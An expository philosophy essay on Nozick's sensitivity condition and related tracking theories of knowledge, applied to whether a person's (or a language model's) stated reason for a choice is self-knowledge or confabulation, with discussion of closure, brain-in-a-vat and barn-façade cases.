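# Sensitivity conditions on knowledge, and whether they tell self-knowledge from confabulation

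## What are self-knowledge, confabulation and a counterfactual test?

Philosophers use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, believes or wants, and, more contentiously, of why one acted as one did. Confabulation is sincerely telling a story about oneself or one's past that doesn't come from the facts it describes. The two can be hard to tell apart, even for the person speaking. Suppose a woman has just rented a flat, and a friend asks why she took that one. She answers sincerely, "I chose this flat because of the price." She may know that the price was her reason, or she may have come up with a plausible reason on the spot.

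Her answer is a self-report, a statement about the speaker's own states, reasons or dispositions. We can ask three questions about it, which people often confuse.

One question is whether her report is true. It is true only if the low rent led her to take the flat. Even if the contract shows a low rent, and a low rent is a good reason to take a flat, the report is false if she took the flat because it was the sixth she had seen that day and she was tired of looking.

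Another is whether the reason named in her report caused her to give that report. The rent may have influenced her choice in March but played no part in what she says in June. Perhaps she has forgotten how she decided, and says "the price" because that is what people generally say about flats. Then she is right only because a stock answer happened to fit. Her report lacks grounding, which is the causal dependence of a self-report on the state it describes.

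Knowledge requires truth, and grounding seems to supply most of what else it needs, but a true and grounded report may still fall short of knowledge. Suppose the rent did influence her choice, and for that reason she circled the figure on the advertisement. Months later, having forgotten all this, she finds the advertisement, sees the circle and concludes that she chose the flat for its price. Her reason helped cause her report. But she circles the rent on nearly every advertisement she keeps, and would almost certainly have circled this one even if the rent had not influenced her. It is therefore at least doubtful that she knows why she chose the flat.

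### Why being right is not enough

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates points out that true opinion is not enough for knowledge, because a lawyer can use sophistry to talk a jury into a belief that happens to be true. The traditional remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, was to add justification as a third condition. To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and they must have a justification for believing it, such as good evidence.

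Justification doesn't get rid of the luck, though. Hetherington (2018), in *Knowing What Knowing Is*, illustrates this with an example that Bertrand Russell gave in 1948. You see that a clock on the wall reads 9:12 and believe that it is 9:12. It is 9:12, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. Your belief is true, and you have decent evidence for it, having relied on clocks all your life. Yet it seems wrong to say that you know the time. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published two cases of justified true belief that also seem to fall short of knowledge. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) accepted his verdict, and many of them have been trying ever since to work out what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief.

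One candidate comes from the clock example. Your belief did not depend on the actual time. If you had walked past at 9:05, the clock would still have read 9:12 and you would still have believed it. In 1981, Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Epistemologists call this condition sensitivity. The tenant with the stock answer also fails this condition, since she would have said "the price" whatever her actual reason had been.

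### "If it was" and "if it had been"

A counterfactual test is a test of this kind. It asks what would have happened if something had been otherwise, and a good deal depends on the grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses a famous pair of sentences to bring this out:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

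The "didn't" sentence is an indicative conditional, and it is true. We know that somebody shot Kennedy, so if Oswald didn't, someone else did. The "hadn't" sentence is a subjunctive conditional, or counterfactual, and as far as anyone knows it is false, because Oswald acted alone and nobody was waiting to take his place. We judge the indicative by working out what follows from what we know about the actual world, and the subjunctive by considering how things would have gone if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy.

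Only the subjunctive conditional is useful for testing whether the tenant knows her reason. The indicative "If the price wasn't her reason, she said it was anyway" is true however well she knows her own mind, because we heard her say it. We want to know whether she *would* have said the price was her reason if it hadn't been.

The standard account of what makes a counterfactual true goes back to Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968). Stalnaker first described how to decide whether to believe a conditional, extending a suggestion of the philosopher F. P. Ramsey. You hypothetically add the "if" part to your beliefs, adjust the rest just enough to keep them consistent, and see whether the "then" part holds. To explain what makes a conditional true, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might have been. "If A, then B" is true when B is true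 in a world where A holds and which otherwise "differs minimally from the actual world".

Adding information to the antecedent (the "if" part) of a true counterfactual can make it false. For a dry match that nobody strikes, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true, because the relevant world is one where I strike the match while it is still dry and the room still has oxygen. Possible worlds where I soak the match in water overnight before striking it don't count against the sentence, because they differ from ours more than the strike requires. They do count once the antecedent includes the soaking, so "If I had soaked this match overnight and struck it, it would have lit" is false.

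David Lewis developed a similar account, in which several worlds can tie for closest. If we write *A* > *C* for "if *A* were the case, *C* would be", the usual simplified rule is that *A* > *C* is true when *C* holds in all of the closest worlds where *A* holds. The conditional also counts as true if there are no *A*-worlds. Lewis's opening example in 1973 was "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". He took this to be about every state of affairs that resembles ours as much as the missing tails permit. Bergström (2025) asks why we should consider all of these rather than only the one that would in fact have obtained, and whether the sentence must really be false, as Lewis's rule implies, if the kangaroos topple in some of them and stay upright in others. Stalnaker's rule avoids ties by requiring the choice of a single world.

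Neither version specifies which worlds are close. Stalnaker conceded that the conditions are vague and that applying them depends largely on pragmatic considerations. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War. Either answer can sound acceptable, depending on whether the context leads us to hold fixed Caesar's brutality or his arsenal.

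The tenant's case is loose in the same way, and here the looseness causes a problem. We want to know what she would have said if the price had not been her reason. Suppose the rent is high and she takes the flat for its light. She would be unlikely to say "the price", so her actual report appears to pass the test. But someone who merely makes up plausible reasons would pass too, because "the price" is not a plausible reason when the rent is high. A more informative comparison keeps the rent low and changes only what moved her. Someone who knows her reasons would then name a different one, while someone with a stock answer would still say "the price". This case is arguably also closer to the actual world, since the advertisement and the contract stay the same.

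To test whether she *knows* her reason, we have to vary that reason and see what happens to her report. It is easy to confuse this with asking whether she would have taken the flat had the rent been higher. That question is about her choice and bears on whether her report is true, but it is an imperfect guide even to that. Suppose the rent decided her, but had it been higher, the short walk to work would have decided her instead. She would have taken the flat either way, but the rent was still her reason. Philosophers who analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals now generally agree that the simple version of that analysis needs refinement.

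### What there is to know about oneself

Most philosophers have thought that people have a special position in relation to their own minds, usually called privileged access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides the idea into two claims: that self-knowledge is more secure than other knowledge, and that we get some of it by a method nobody else can use on us. In practice, privileged access means that a person can learn about her own states in a way that an observer with the same public evidence cannot. How plausible this is depends heavily on the kind of state.

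Sensations are the strongest case. Descartes held that even an all-powerful deceiver could not make him wrong about whether he *seemed* to feel warm, and many philosophers still think there is no gap between how a pain seems and how it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* recounts a proposed counterexample from Paul Churchland, in which torturers press a hot iron to a captured spy's back nineteen times, then an ice cube. Churchland suggests that the spy would react to the ice much as before and mistakenly think he was in pain. A thought experiment can't show that such mistakes happen, but this one makes them easier to imagine.

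Beliefs and desires are less straightforward. Gareth Evans observed that when you are asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world rather than your own mind. That seems a good way of finding out what you think now. But believing or wanting something also involves being disposed to act, reason and feel in certain ways, and you may not be able to detect those dispositions by a quick look inward. Krista Lawlor describes a woman, Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and catches herself thinking "have another". To tell whether she wants another child or just had an idle thought, she may have to imagine holding a newborn and notice how that makes her feel.

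The tenant's report belongs to a third group, the causes of one's own conduct, where the case for privileged access is weakest. "Because of the price" is a claim about cause and effect in the past. She may remember looking at the rent and being pleased by it, but that memory doesn't show that the rent made the difference to her decision. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people routinely get such claims wrong. Even a firm believer in privileged access could accept this, since authority about one's present pain doesn't imply authority about what influenced one's past choices.

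### Confabulation, in the clinic and outside it

The word "confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and clinicians were the first to use it as a technical term. In the late nineteenth century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who made false statements they believed were true. He called these statements "pseudo-reminiscences". According to *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011), Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin later called the phenomenon confabulation. Many of the early patients were malnourished alcoholics with severe memory loss, and others had brain injuries.

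Patients who confabulate sometimes act on their stories. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a brain aneurysm ruptured, who was convinced that she worked at the clinic. She repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. A young lawyer with encephalitis searched desperately for her files, sure that she was due in court. Both women's beliefs had some basis in their past lives but didn't fit the present.

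A milder exchange shows how one confabulation can lead to another. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, whose memory is poor because of frontal brain damage. He says, correctly, that he is married with four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says that they are adopted. This is false, but he believes it, so he isn't lying. He fills a gap in his memory with an answer that fits what he has just said. Clinicians sometimes call confabulation "honest lying", a phrase that StatPearls repeats in its definition.

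From there the word spread to healthy people explaining ordinary choices. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to take the pair furthest to the right, and then gave reasons such as softness or colour. Bortolotti imagines three of these shoppers, each of whom says, "I chose this pair because it was the brightest":

- Sylvia did choose the pair because it looked brightest to her. She is wrong about the stockings and right about her reason, so she is not confabulating.
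- Roberto chose it because of its position, has no idea that he did, and offers brightness as the explanation. He is confabulating.
- Swati also chose it because of its position, but she takes "why?" as a request to justify the choice. She names a feature that would be a good reason for buying stockings, without trying to say what moved her.

We can't tell the three apart by what they say, and the tenant could be any one of them. Roberto knows which pair he chose and that he prefers it, but on Bortolotti's account he lacks access to how the preference came about.

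The step from Henry to Roberto is a large one. Schnider traces the behaviour of patients like the psychiatrist to damage in or near one region at the front of the brain, and Lorente-Rovira and colleagues hold that false memories in healthy people arise by a different mechanism from the pathological kind. So the clinical findings tell us little about why a tenant might misreport her reasons. What the cases share is a sincere report that the state or event it describes did not produce. (Whether the report must also be false is in dispute. Many clinical definitions require it, while Bortolotti and *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* allow that a confabulator may be right by accident.)

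### Language models

A computer program can also produce the sentence "I chose this flat because of the price." A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which developers set by training the model to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it written by people. For each input, the model also computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The activations change with every input while the weights stay the same, and researchers can record activations or overwrite them during the calculation. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights and can give a model a new tendency,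 such as picking the cheapest flat on any list. People often explain in writing why they chose their flats, so a model trained on that writing can give price as its reason whether or not price affected its choice. But a researcher can change what drives the model's choice, leave the rent the same, and see whether the explanation changes too, which is very hard to do with a person.

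## What does the sensitivity condition require?

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint of a chapter from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, proposes that a person S knows that *p* if and only if:

1. *p* is true.
2. S believes *p*.
3. If *p* were false, S wouldn't believe it.
4. If *p* were true, S would believe it.

With B*p* for "S believes that *p*", ¬ for "not" and > still for the counterfactual, the four conditions are (1) *p*, (2) B*p*, (3) ¬*p* > ¬B*p* and (4) *p* > B*p*. Condition 3 is sensitivity and condition 4 is adherence. (Nozick called condition 3 "variation". Becker and Black note in *The resilience of sensitivity* that he used "sensitivity" for conditions 3 and 4 together.) Nozick says that a belief that meets both "tracks" the truth.

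### What each condition adds

The first two conditions require only a true belief, which a lucky guesser also has. Nozick rejects the proposal to exclude lucky guesses by requiring that the fact cause the belief, partly because it makes it hard to account for knowledge of mathematics or ethics, and partly because a belief can meet this requirement without being knowledge. In his example, a man floats in a tank, oblivious to his surroundings, while scientists stimulate his brain. One day they give him the belief that he is floating in a tank while someone stimulates his brain. The belief is true, and his being in the tank is part of what caused it, but he doesn't know that he is in the tank.

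Nozick replaces the causal requirement with condition 3. The two usually give the same result, because removing a cause usually removes its effect, but they differ when a backup cause would have produced the same belief.

Condition 3 concerns only the situation that *would* obtain if *p* were false, so S can meet it even if there are other possible situations in which she would be fooled. Suppose you believe that there is a cup on your table. Someone could in principle have put a perfect hologram there, and you would have fallen for it. But if the cup weren't on the table, it would be in the sink, and you would see a bare table and wouldn't believe that a cup was there.

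The man in the tank passes condition 3, however, because he wouldn't believe he was in the tank if he weren't. On Nozick's view, he still doesn't know he is in the tank, since the scientists could just as well have given him some other belief, including the belief that he was *not* in a tank. There are situations very like his own in which he is in the tank and doesn't believe it, so he fails condition 4.

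Nozick also applies condition 4 to a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A dictator dies, and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Then all the country's media falsely deny the story, and everyone who hears the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One man misses the denial and goes on believing the original story. If the dictator were alive, there would have been no story and the man wouldn't believe it, so he meets condition 3. But he could easily have heard the denial and given up his belief, so he fails condition 4, and Nozick concludes that he doesn't know. Some readers will think that he does know and was merely lucky to miss the denial. If so, condition 4 is too strict.

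Under the usual rule, condition 4 holds if S believes *p* in the closest world where *p* is true. If *p* is true, that world is the actual one, so condition 4 would follow from conditions 1 and 2 and add nothing. Nozick therefore needs a stronger reading, on which S must also believe *p* in the other close worlds where *p* is true. In his example, someone emits a photon and it goes left. It doesn't follow that if someone were to emit it, it would go left, since it might have gone elsewhere.

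Nozick says very little about how close a possible world must be to the actual one to count as close, as Baumann observes in *Nozick's defense of closure*. Adherence concerns only worlds near the actual one, while sensitivity concerns the nearest worlds where *p* is false, which can be very far away.

### Dretske and Goldman

Fred Dretske built a counterfactual into an account of knowledge a decade before Nozick, who learned of this from friends who read his draft. *Tracking Theories of Knowledge* (Adams 2005) traces this family of theories back to a causal theory that Alvin Goldman published in 1967, and recounts the example Dretske used to show why a causal chain isn't enough for knowledge. Harold buys a ticket in a lottery for a Porsche, at odds of 10,000 to 1. His rich friend Rockaford decides to buy him a Porsche if he loses. You know all this, but not the result of the draw. When you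 see Harold driving a new Porsche, you conclude that Rockaford bought it. You are right, Rockaford's purchase caused your belief, and you can correctly reconstruct how. But you don't know where the car came from, because you would have seen and believed the same thing if Harold had won.

Dretske's remedy, in 1971, was to require a conclusive reason. Clarke, Adams and Barker (2017) give his conditions in *Methods Matter*: S believes *p* on the basis of a reason R; R would not be the case unless *p* were the case; and S either knows R or has R as an experience. To test the second condition, we hold fixed only the circumstances that are logically and causally independent of *p*, because holding everything fixed would make the test trivial.

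In one of Dretske's examples, a parent reads 98.6 on a thermometer and concludes that the child's temperature is normal. The reading is a conclusive reason if the thermometer works, but not if it is defective and might show 98.6 even when the child has a fever.

This is close to Nozick's condition 3, but Dretske's counterfactual links the fact to the *evidence*, whereas Nozick's links it to the *belief*. Suppose the thermometer works perfectly and the parent believes its reading of 98.6, but is so anxious for good news that they would have dismissed a reading of 103 as a glitch. Dretske's condition still holds, because the thermometer wouldn't have read 98.6 if the child had a fever. Nozick's fails, because even then the parent would have looked at the thermometer and believed the child was well. Dretske also has no counterpart to condition 4, as Nozick pointed out.

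Goldman returned to the problem in 1976 with an account of perceptual knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, the account requires that a person be able to discriminate the actual situation from the relevant alternatives. There must be no relevant situation in which an equivalent experience would give the person the same belief when it was false. Suppose Henry, driving through the countryside, correctly identifies a barn, but the other "barns" in the area are façades that look just like barns from the road. Henry couldn't have told a façade from the real barn, so he doesn't know that what he sees is a barn.

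Whether Henry knows then depends on which alternatives are relevant. If the only façades are in another country, presumably he does know. Nozick, unlike Goldman, used counterfactuals to determine which alternatives are relevant. On his account, the possibility of a façade is relevant if, had there been no barn, there would or might have been a façade in its place.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose the field would have stayed empty if the farmer hadn't built this particular barn, but Henry might easily have stopped instead at a façade half a mile up the road. He passes Nozick's condition 3, because he wouldn't take an empty field for a barn. But he seems to fail Goldman's test, because he could easily have had the same experience in front of the façade.

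### A Gettier case, a lottery ticket and a brain in a vat

To apply condition 3, we find the closest world where *p* is false and ask what S believes there. Nozick's version of a Gettier case has two other people in his office. He has excellent evidence that the first owns a Ford, but that person no longer does. The second, a stranger to him, owns one. Nozick believes that someone in his office owns a Ford. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but it isn't knowledge.

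The first person already has no Ford, so the belief would be false if the stranger had none either, or were not in the office. Nozick would still have his misleading evidence about the first person, so he would still believe that someone in the office owns a Ford. He therefore fails condition 3, which is the result we wanted.

Now suppose a woman holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. The draw has taken place and her ticket has lost. She hasn't heard the result, but the odds against her were so heavy that she believes she lost. In the closest world where her belief is false, a few balls fell differently and her number came up. She still hasn't heard the result there, and the odds were the same, so she still believes she lost. Her belief is therefore also insensitive. This fits a common intuition, which Oliveira also reports in *Externalism About Knowledge*, that we don't know we won't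 win the lottery.

The size of the lottery makes no difference. With a billion tickets, her belief would be even more likely to be true, and the world where she wins would still differ from ours only in how a few balls fell. But if she reads the winning number in the newspaper, her belief becomes sensitive, because if her ticket had won, the paper would have printed her number. That holds even if newspapers misprint lottery results more often than once in a million. So condition 3 doesn't measure how likely S is to be right.

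The brain in a vat is a more extreme version of the man in the tank. Someone stimulates its nerves so as to give it exactly the experiences you are having now. Nozick uses a tank near the star Alpha Centauri and compares two of his own beliefs:

- "I am awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem." If this were false, he would be standing up, or lying down, or perhaps in a neighbouring town. In that world he wouldn't believe that he was sitting on a chair in Jerusalem. The belief is sensitive, and Nozick says he knows it.
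- "I am not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri." If this were false, he would be floating in the tank. That world is extremely remote, but condition 3 sends us to the nearest world where the belief is false, wherever that is. In the tank he would have all his present experiences and would still believe that he was not in a tank. The belief is insensitive, and he doesn't know it.

So Nozick agrees with the sceptic that he doesn't know he isn't in a tank on Alpha Centauri, but thinks he still knows that he is sitting in Jerusalem. The possibility of the tank doesn't threaten that knowledge, because he wouldn't have been in the tank if he had got up. This means that he can know he is sitting in Jerusalem and deduce that he isn't in the tank without knowing what he has deduced, which many philosophers find unacceptable.

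### Why the method matters

The simple version of condition 3 gives the wrong result when S would have formed the same belief in a different way. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees her grandson when he visits and believes that he is well. If he were ill, he would have stayed at home, and the family would have told her that he was well to avoid upsetting her. She would then still believe that he was well, so she fails condition 3, even though she can see him and obviously knows that he is well.

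Nozick's solution is to hold fixed the way she forms her belief, which he calls the method. In the version that Clarke and colleagues quote from his book, S must believe *p* via some method M, and conditions 3 and 4 consider only situations in which S uses M to settle whether *p* is true. Condition 3 requires that M wouldn't lead S to believe *p* if *p* were false, and condition 4 requires that it would if *p* were true.

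The grandmother's method is looking at her grandson, so we have to imagine that he is ill *and* that she looks at him. She would then see that he was ill, so her belief is sensitive after all. What her relatives would have told her over the phone doesn't matter, because she isn't relying on them. Condition 4 also needs to be restricted to the method she uses. Adams points out that without this restriction, only God would believe *p* whenever *p* was true, since the rest of us need some way of finding out.

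A person can use a method without knowing what it is. On Nozick's view, when a belief rests on an experience, any method that feels the same "from the inside" counts as the same method. Nozick therefore holds that he and the man in the tank use the same method, since both rely on the same experience. His verdict on the tank depends on this. Otherwise, one could object that the tank world is irrelevant because Nozick forms his beliefs by using his eyes and a man in a tank doesn't see anything. Philosophers still disagree about how finely to divide methods.

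### When someone uses more than one method

The grandmother uses one method and would have used another in different circumstances, but people can also hold a belief on two grounds at once. In a case that Nozick discusses, a father believes that his son is innocent of a crime, partly out of faith in him and partly because the evidence in court shows it. Suppose the evidence tracks the truth but the father's faith doesn't, since he would have had it even if his son were guilty. Does he know that his son is innocent?

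Nozick answers with what Clarke and colleagues call his "outweighing" account. S knows that *p* if at least one of S's methods meets all four conditions and outweighs any others that fail them. Roughly, one method outweighs another if S would go with it when the two conflict. So the father knows that his son is innocent if he would have accepted the evidence over his faith had the evidence pointed to guilt. If he would instead have kept his faith and explained the evidence away, he doesn't know, even though he has seen a good proof of his son's innocence.

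### Applying the conditions to the flat

Suppose the rent was low and the tenant says, "I chose this flat because of the price." Let *p* be the proposition that the price was her reason. Condition 1 holds if the low rent did lead her to take the flat. Condition 2 holds if she believes that it did. If she is only offering her friend a good justification, with no view about why she chose the flat, condition 2 fails and there is no belief to test.

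For condition 3 we need the closest world where the price was *not* her reason. We hold fixed the flat, the rent, the advertisement, the contract, the fact that she signed it and her friend's question. We change her reason, so that she took the flat for, say, the light in the kitchen. We then let that change affect what she tells people that week and what she remembers months later. Finally, she answers her friend by the same method as before. If her method is to think back to the decision, and in that world she would remember the light, her actual belief is sensitive. The tenant with the stock answer still fails condition 3.

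The verdict can go wrong if we describe the method too narrowly. *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington 2020) shows this with the grandmother. If her method is "watching Grandson zipping around", then holding it fixed means that he zips around even in the world where he is ill, so she can't tell that he is ill and fails the condition. Likewise, if the tenant's method is "consulting her memory of choosing on price", she has that memory even in a world where she didn't choose on price, and no tenant could pass. The method has to be something like "thinking back to the decision", which leaves open what she finds.

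Her evidence doesn't always change, though. She may remember only that the low rent pleased her. If the light had decided the matter, the low rent would probably have pleased her just as much, so she would have the same memory and might draw the same conclusion. In that case she fails the condition because her evidence is the same in both worlds.

Whether she passes can also depend on how we imagine the price not being her reason. Suppose she was short of money all spring. She has forgotten how she decided, but reasons that anyone so short of money must have chosen on price. Being poor both made the price her reason and makes her believe that it was. If we imagine that she had more money and so didn't choose on price, she wouldn't draw the inference, and she would pass. If we imagine instead that she was just as poor but chose on the day because of the light, she would still draw the inference,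 and she would fail.

Philosophers call a counterfactual "backtracking" when it changes an earlier cause in this way. Barrington argues that Nozick has to allow some backtracking. For example, when you see lightning nearby and believe you are about to hear thunder, your belief is sensitive only if we suppose that without the thunder there would have been no lightning. Barrington adds that we shouldn't backtrack when changing the earlier cause would be the larger departure from the actual world. Giving the tenant a spring's worth of extra money is a larger change than giving her a different thought during one viewing, so we should suppose she is still poor, and her belief is insensitive. This may seem harsh, since her inference is sensible, but the lottery player's sensible inference also led to an insensitive belief.

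The tenant may also be in the grandmother's position. Suppose the tenant does remember choosing her flat for its price. If she had taken it because she was tired of looking, she would have had no such decision to remember, and would have fallen back on the stock answer, "the price". Whether her actual belief is sensitive depends on whether remembering and falling back on a stock answer are different methods. If they are, we ignore the stock answer, just as we ignored the relatives on the phone. But if the stock answer would have come to her with the same feeling of remembering, the two seem to count as one method under Nozick's "from the inside" rule, and her belief is then not sensitive even though her memory is genuine.

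To test condition 4, we keep the price as her reason and change small details. We might suppose that her friend asks a week later, that she is in a hurry, or that her sister remarks beforehand that she obviously took the flat for its light. If she would still believe that she took it for the price, she meets the condition. If her sister might easily have made that remark, and it would have changed her belief, she fails the condition, like the man who missed the denial of the dictator's death.

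She may also believe that her reason was the price both because she remembers deciding on it and because she thinks of herself as a careful person who always goes by price. Her view of herself would lead her to believe this whatever her reason had been. On Nozick's rule for several methods, she knows her reason only if she would believe her memory over her view of herself if the two conflicted. So we would have to find out what she would believe if she remembered choosing because of the light in the kitchen but still thought of herself as someone who always goes by price.

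## What are the objections to sensitivity, and does safety do better?

Many epistemologists reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, even though it handles the cases of lottery tickets and stopped clocks well. If they are right that people can know things they believe insensitively, the tenant could fail condition 3 and still know why she chose the flat.

### Closure, hands and the vat

Closure is the principle that one can come to know what one competently deduces from things one knows. Without something like it, it is hard to see how anyone learns anything from a proof. But it conflicts with sensitivity:

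1. I know that I have hands.
2. From this I competently deduce that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. By closure, I therefore know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
4. But this belief is insensitive, like Nozick's belief about the tank. If knowledge requires sensitivity, I don't know it.

Nozick gave up closure, but most philosophers kept it and gave up sensitivity instead. Baumann thinks that if any objection to Nozick's theory is fatal, it is that the theory conflicts with closure.

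Nozick accepted that several forms of deduction can extend knowledge, such as joining two known propositions with "and", but he denied that someone who knows "A and B" can always come to know B by deducing it. In his example, he knows that he is in Emerson Hall. "I am in Emerson Hall" is equivalent to "I am in Emerson Hall and I am not a brain in a vat far away from it", so he knows the longer statement too. (If it were false, he would be in some other building and would believe he was there.) Yet he can't come to know that he isn't a brain in a vat far away by deducing it from the longer statement. Keith DeRose called claims like "I know I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat" abominable conjunctions.

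Still, some faultless deductions don't seem to give us knowledge. Baumann imagines that you read 66 degrees on a reliable thermometer. You know that the temperature is 66 and that the thermometer reads 66, so you deduce that the thermometer is right on this occasion. But you haven't checked the thermometer, so it seems wrong to say you know it is right. Nozick had a principle that gives this result. Roughly, you know *q* by inferring it from *p* only if you wouldn't believe *p* if *q* were false. If the thermometer were wrong, you would still believe that the temperature was 66, so you don't know that it is right. The same principle implies that I can't come to know by inference that I'm not in the vat. On Baumann's reading, Nozick replaced closure with a stricter principle.

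But the stricter principle doesn't always agree with condition 3. Suppose I know that Hans owns an animal that barks, and I infer that he owns a dog. If he didn't own a dog, he would own a silent wolf, which I would take for a silent dog. I wouldn't believe that it barked, so I satisfy Nozick's inference principle. But I would still believe that Hans owned a dog, so I fail condition 3. Baumann thinks we should follow the inference principle here, which seems right.

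DeRose uses insensitivity to explain why sceptical arguments persuade us. When I consider whether I'm a brain in a vat, I notice that I would believe I wasn't one even if I were, and this makes me reluctant to say that I know. On his view, the standard for "knowing" varies with the conversation, and talk of vats tends to raise it until only a sensitive belief would count as knowledge. By that high standard I don't know that I have hands either. By everyday standards I know both that I have hands and that I'm not a brain in a vat, so closure holds at each standard. This explains why the sceptic's argument seems strong when we discuss it but has no effect on ordinary conversation.

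DeRose noticed, though, that some insensitive beliefs still seem to be knowledge. For example, I believe that I am not an intelligent dog who always wrongly thinks it has hands. This belief is insensitive, since such a dog would also deny being one, but hardly anyone feels that they don't know it. (Beliefs about whether one's own beliefs are true raise a similar difficulty.) According to DeRose, this is because the dog hypothesis, unlike the vat hypothesis, doesn't explain how I came to be wrong about my hands.

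### Repairs that keep closure

*In Defense of Sensitivity* (Black and Murphy 2007) turns DeRose's observation into a condition on knowledge. A person knows *p* by some method only if either her belief is sensitive, or the falsity of *p* would not explain how the same method could mislead her about something else we take her to know. For example, I know by sight that I have hands. Being the deluded dog would mean I had no hands, but it wouldn't explain how sight had misled me into thinking I did.

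Black and Murphy's version includes the words "that same method" to block a counterexample about a handless creature that thinks it has hands because it relies on a faulty sonar that it can't detect. The sonar explains the creature's mistake, so on DeRose's version I don't know that I'm not such a creature. But I don't use sonar, and the hypothesis doesn't explain how *looking* could mislead me, so on Black and Murphy's version I can know that I'm not one.

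Black and Murphy's condition also handles a case from Goldman. I see a dachshund and infer that there is a dog in front of me. If there had been no dog, there would have been a wolf, and I would have taken it for a dog. So my belief that there is a dog is insensitive, though I obviously know there is one. Since I wouldn't have taken the wolf for a dachshund, Black and Murphy can say that I know. They leave the brain-in-a-vat case undecided, because their verdict depends on whether the brain forms its beliefs by the same method as I do.

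In *Sensitivity and Closure*, Roush (2012) saves closure by no longer treating sensitivity as necessary for knowledge. Under her 2005 theory, a person knows *p* if their belief tracks *p* (a test Roush states in probabilities), or if they know other things and know that those things imply *p*. Anthony Brueckner objected that the theory stipulates closure without explaining it, and that it makes it too easy to know that we aren't brains in vats.

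Roush replies that rival theories do no better, but she also found a problem with her own. Each step of inference adds some potential for error. If a person meets every requirement at 95%, her sensitivity to the conclusion is at least 90% after one step, but this guaranteed minimum drops to 81% after three steps and could fall almost to zero over a long chain. So in 2012 Roush changed the second clause to require that the person *track* the premises, which limits knowledge by inference to a single step, or to whatever number of steps we are willing to tolerate. As a result, closure no longer holds in full, since a person can't extend her knowledge indefinitely by reasoning from what she knows only by inference.

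Roush denies that the usual deduction from "I have a hand" to "I'm not a brain in a vat" is valid, because a brain in a vat could have a hand. My having a hand implies only that I'm not a *handless* brain in a vat, which is no more surprising than my not being any other handless thing.

Barker and Adams apply the sensitivity requirement to the reasons for a belief instead of the belief itself. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* holds that a person knows *p* if *p* is true and she believes it for reasons that wouldn't have obtained if *p* had been false. This is very close to Dretske's theory of conclusive reasons, but Dretske thought his theory required giving up closure, and Barker and Adams disagree. In their example, a boy called Jimmy sees a zebra at London Zoo. There are no zonkeys (crosses between a zebra and a donkey) nearby, so if the animal weren't a zebra, it would be something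 like a giraffe and wouldn't look like a zebra to him. He therefore knows that it is a zebra. He then deduces that it isn't a zonkey, although he couldn't tell a zonkey from a zebra by looking. His reason for this conclusion is the *fact* that the animal is a zebra. That fact wouldn't obtain if the animal were a zonkey, so he knows that it isn't one.

This makes closure nearly automatic. Whenever *p* implies *q*, the fact that *p* is a reason that wouldn't have obtained if *q* were false, so anyone who knows *p* has a good enough reason for whatever she deduces from it. Many people will still feel that Jimmy has found out nothing about zonkeys. Barker and Adams can answer that he lacks the "contrastive" knowledge of his mother, a zoologist, who can tell by looking that the animal is a zebra *rather than* a zonkey.

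### Kripke's red barn

These repairs all let a conclusion get its status as knowledge from a premise, but in a case from Saul Kripke, the premise itself is the problem. Topey's *Saving Sensitivity* describes a region where real barns are always red and the many papier-mâché fakes are all green. A visitor who knows none of this sees a red barn in a field. If that barn hadn't been there, a green fake would have stood in its place.

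Her belief that there is a barn is insensitive, because she would have taken the green fake for a barn, but her belief that there is a red barn is sensitive, because she wouldn't have taken it for a red one. So on Nozick's theory she knows that there is a red barn but not that there is a barn. This failure of closure is harder to accept than one involving remote sceptical hypotheses, because the inference is an ordinary one about a building.

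Fred Adams and Murray Clarke reply that we should look at her method, which is to believe that there is a barn because of its reddish, barnish look. A green fake wouldn't have had that look, so she wouldn't have formed the belief by that method. On this reply she knows both that there is a barn and that there is a red barn. The account in terms of reasons gives the same result, since she wouldn't have had that visual experience if there had been no barn. But Kelly Becker objects that this solves the wrong problem, because most people think that she knows neither.

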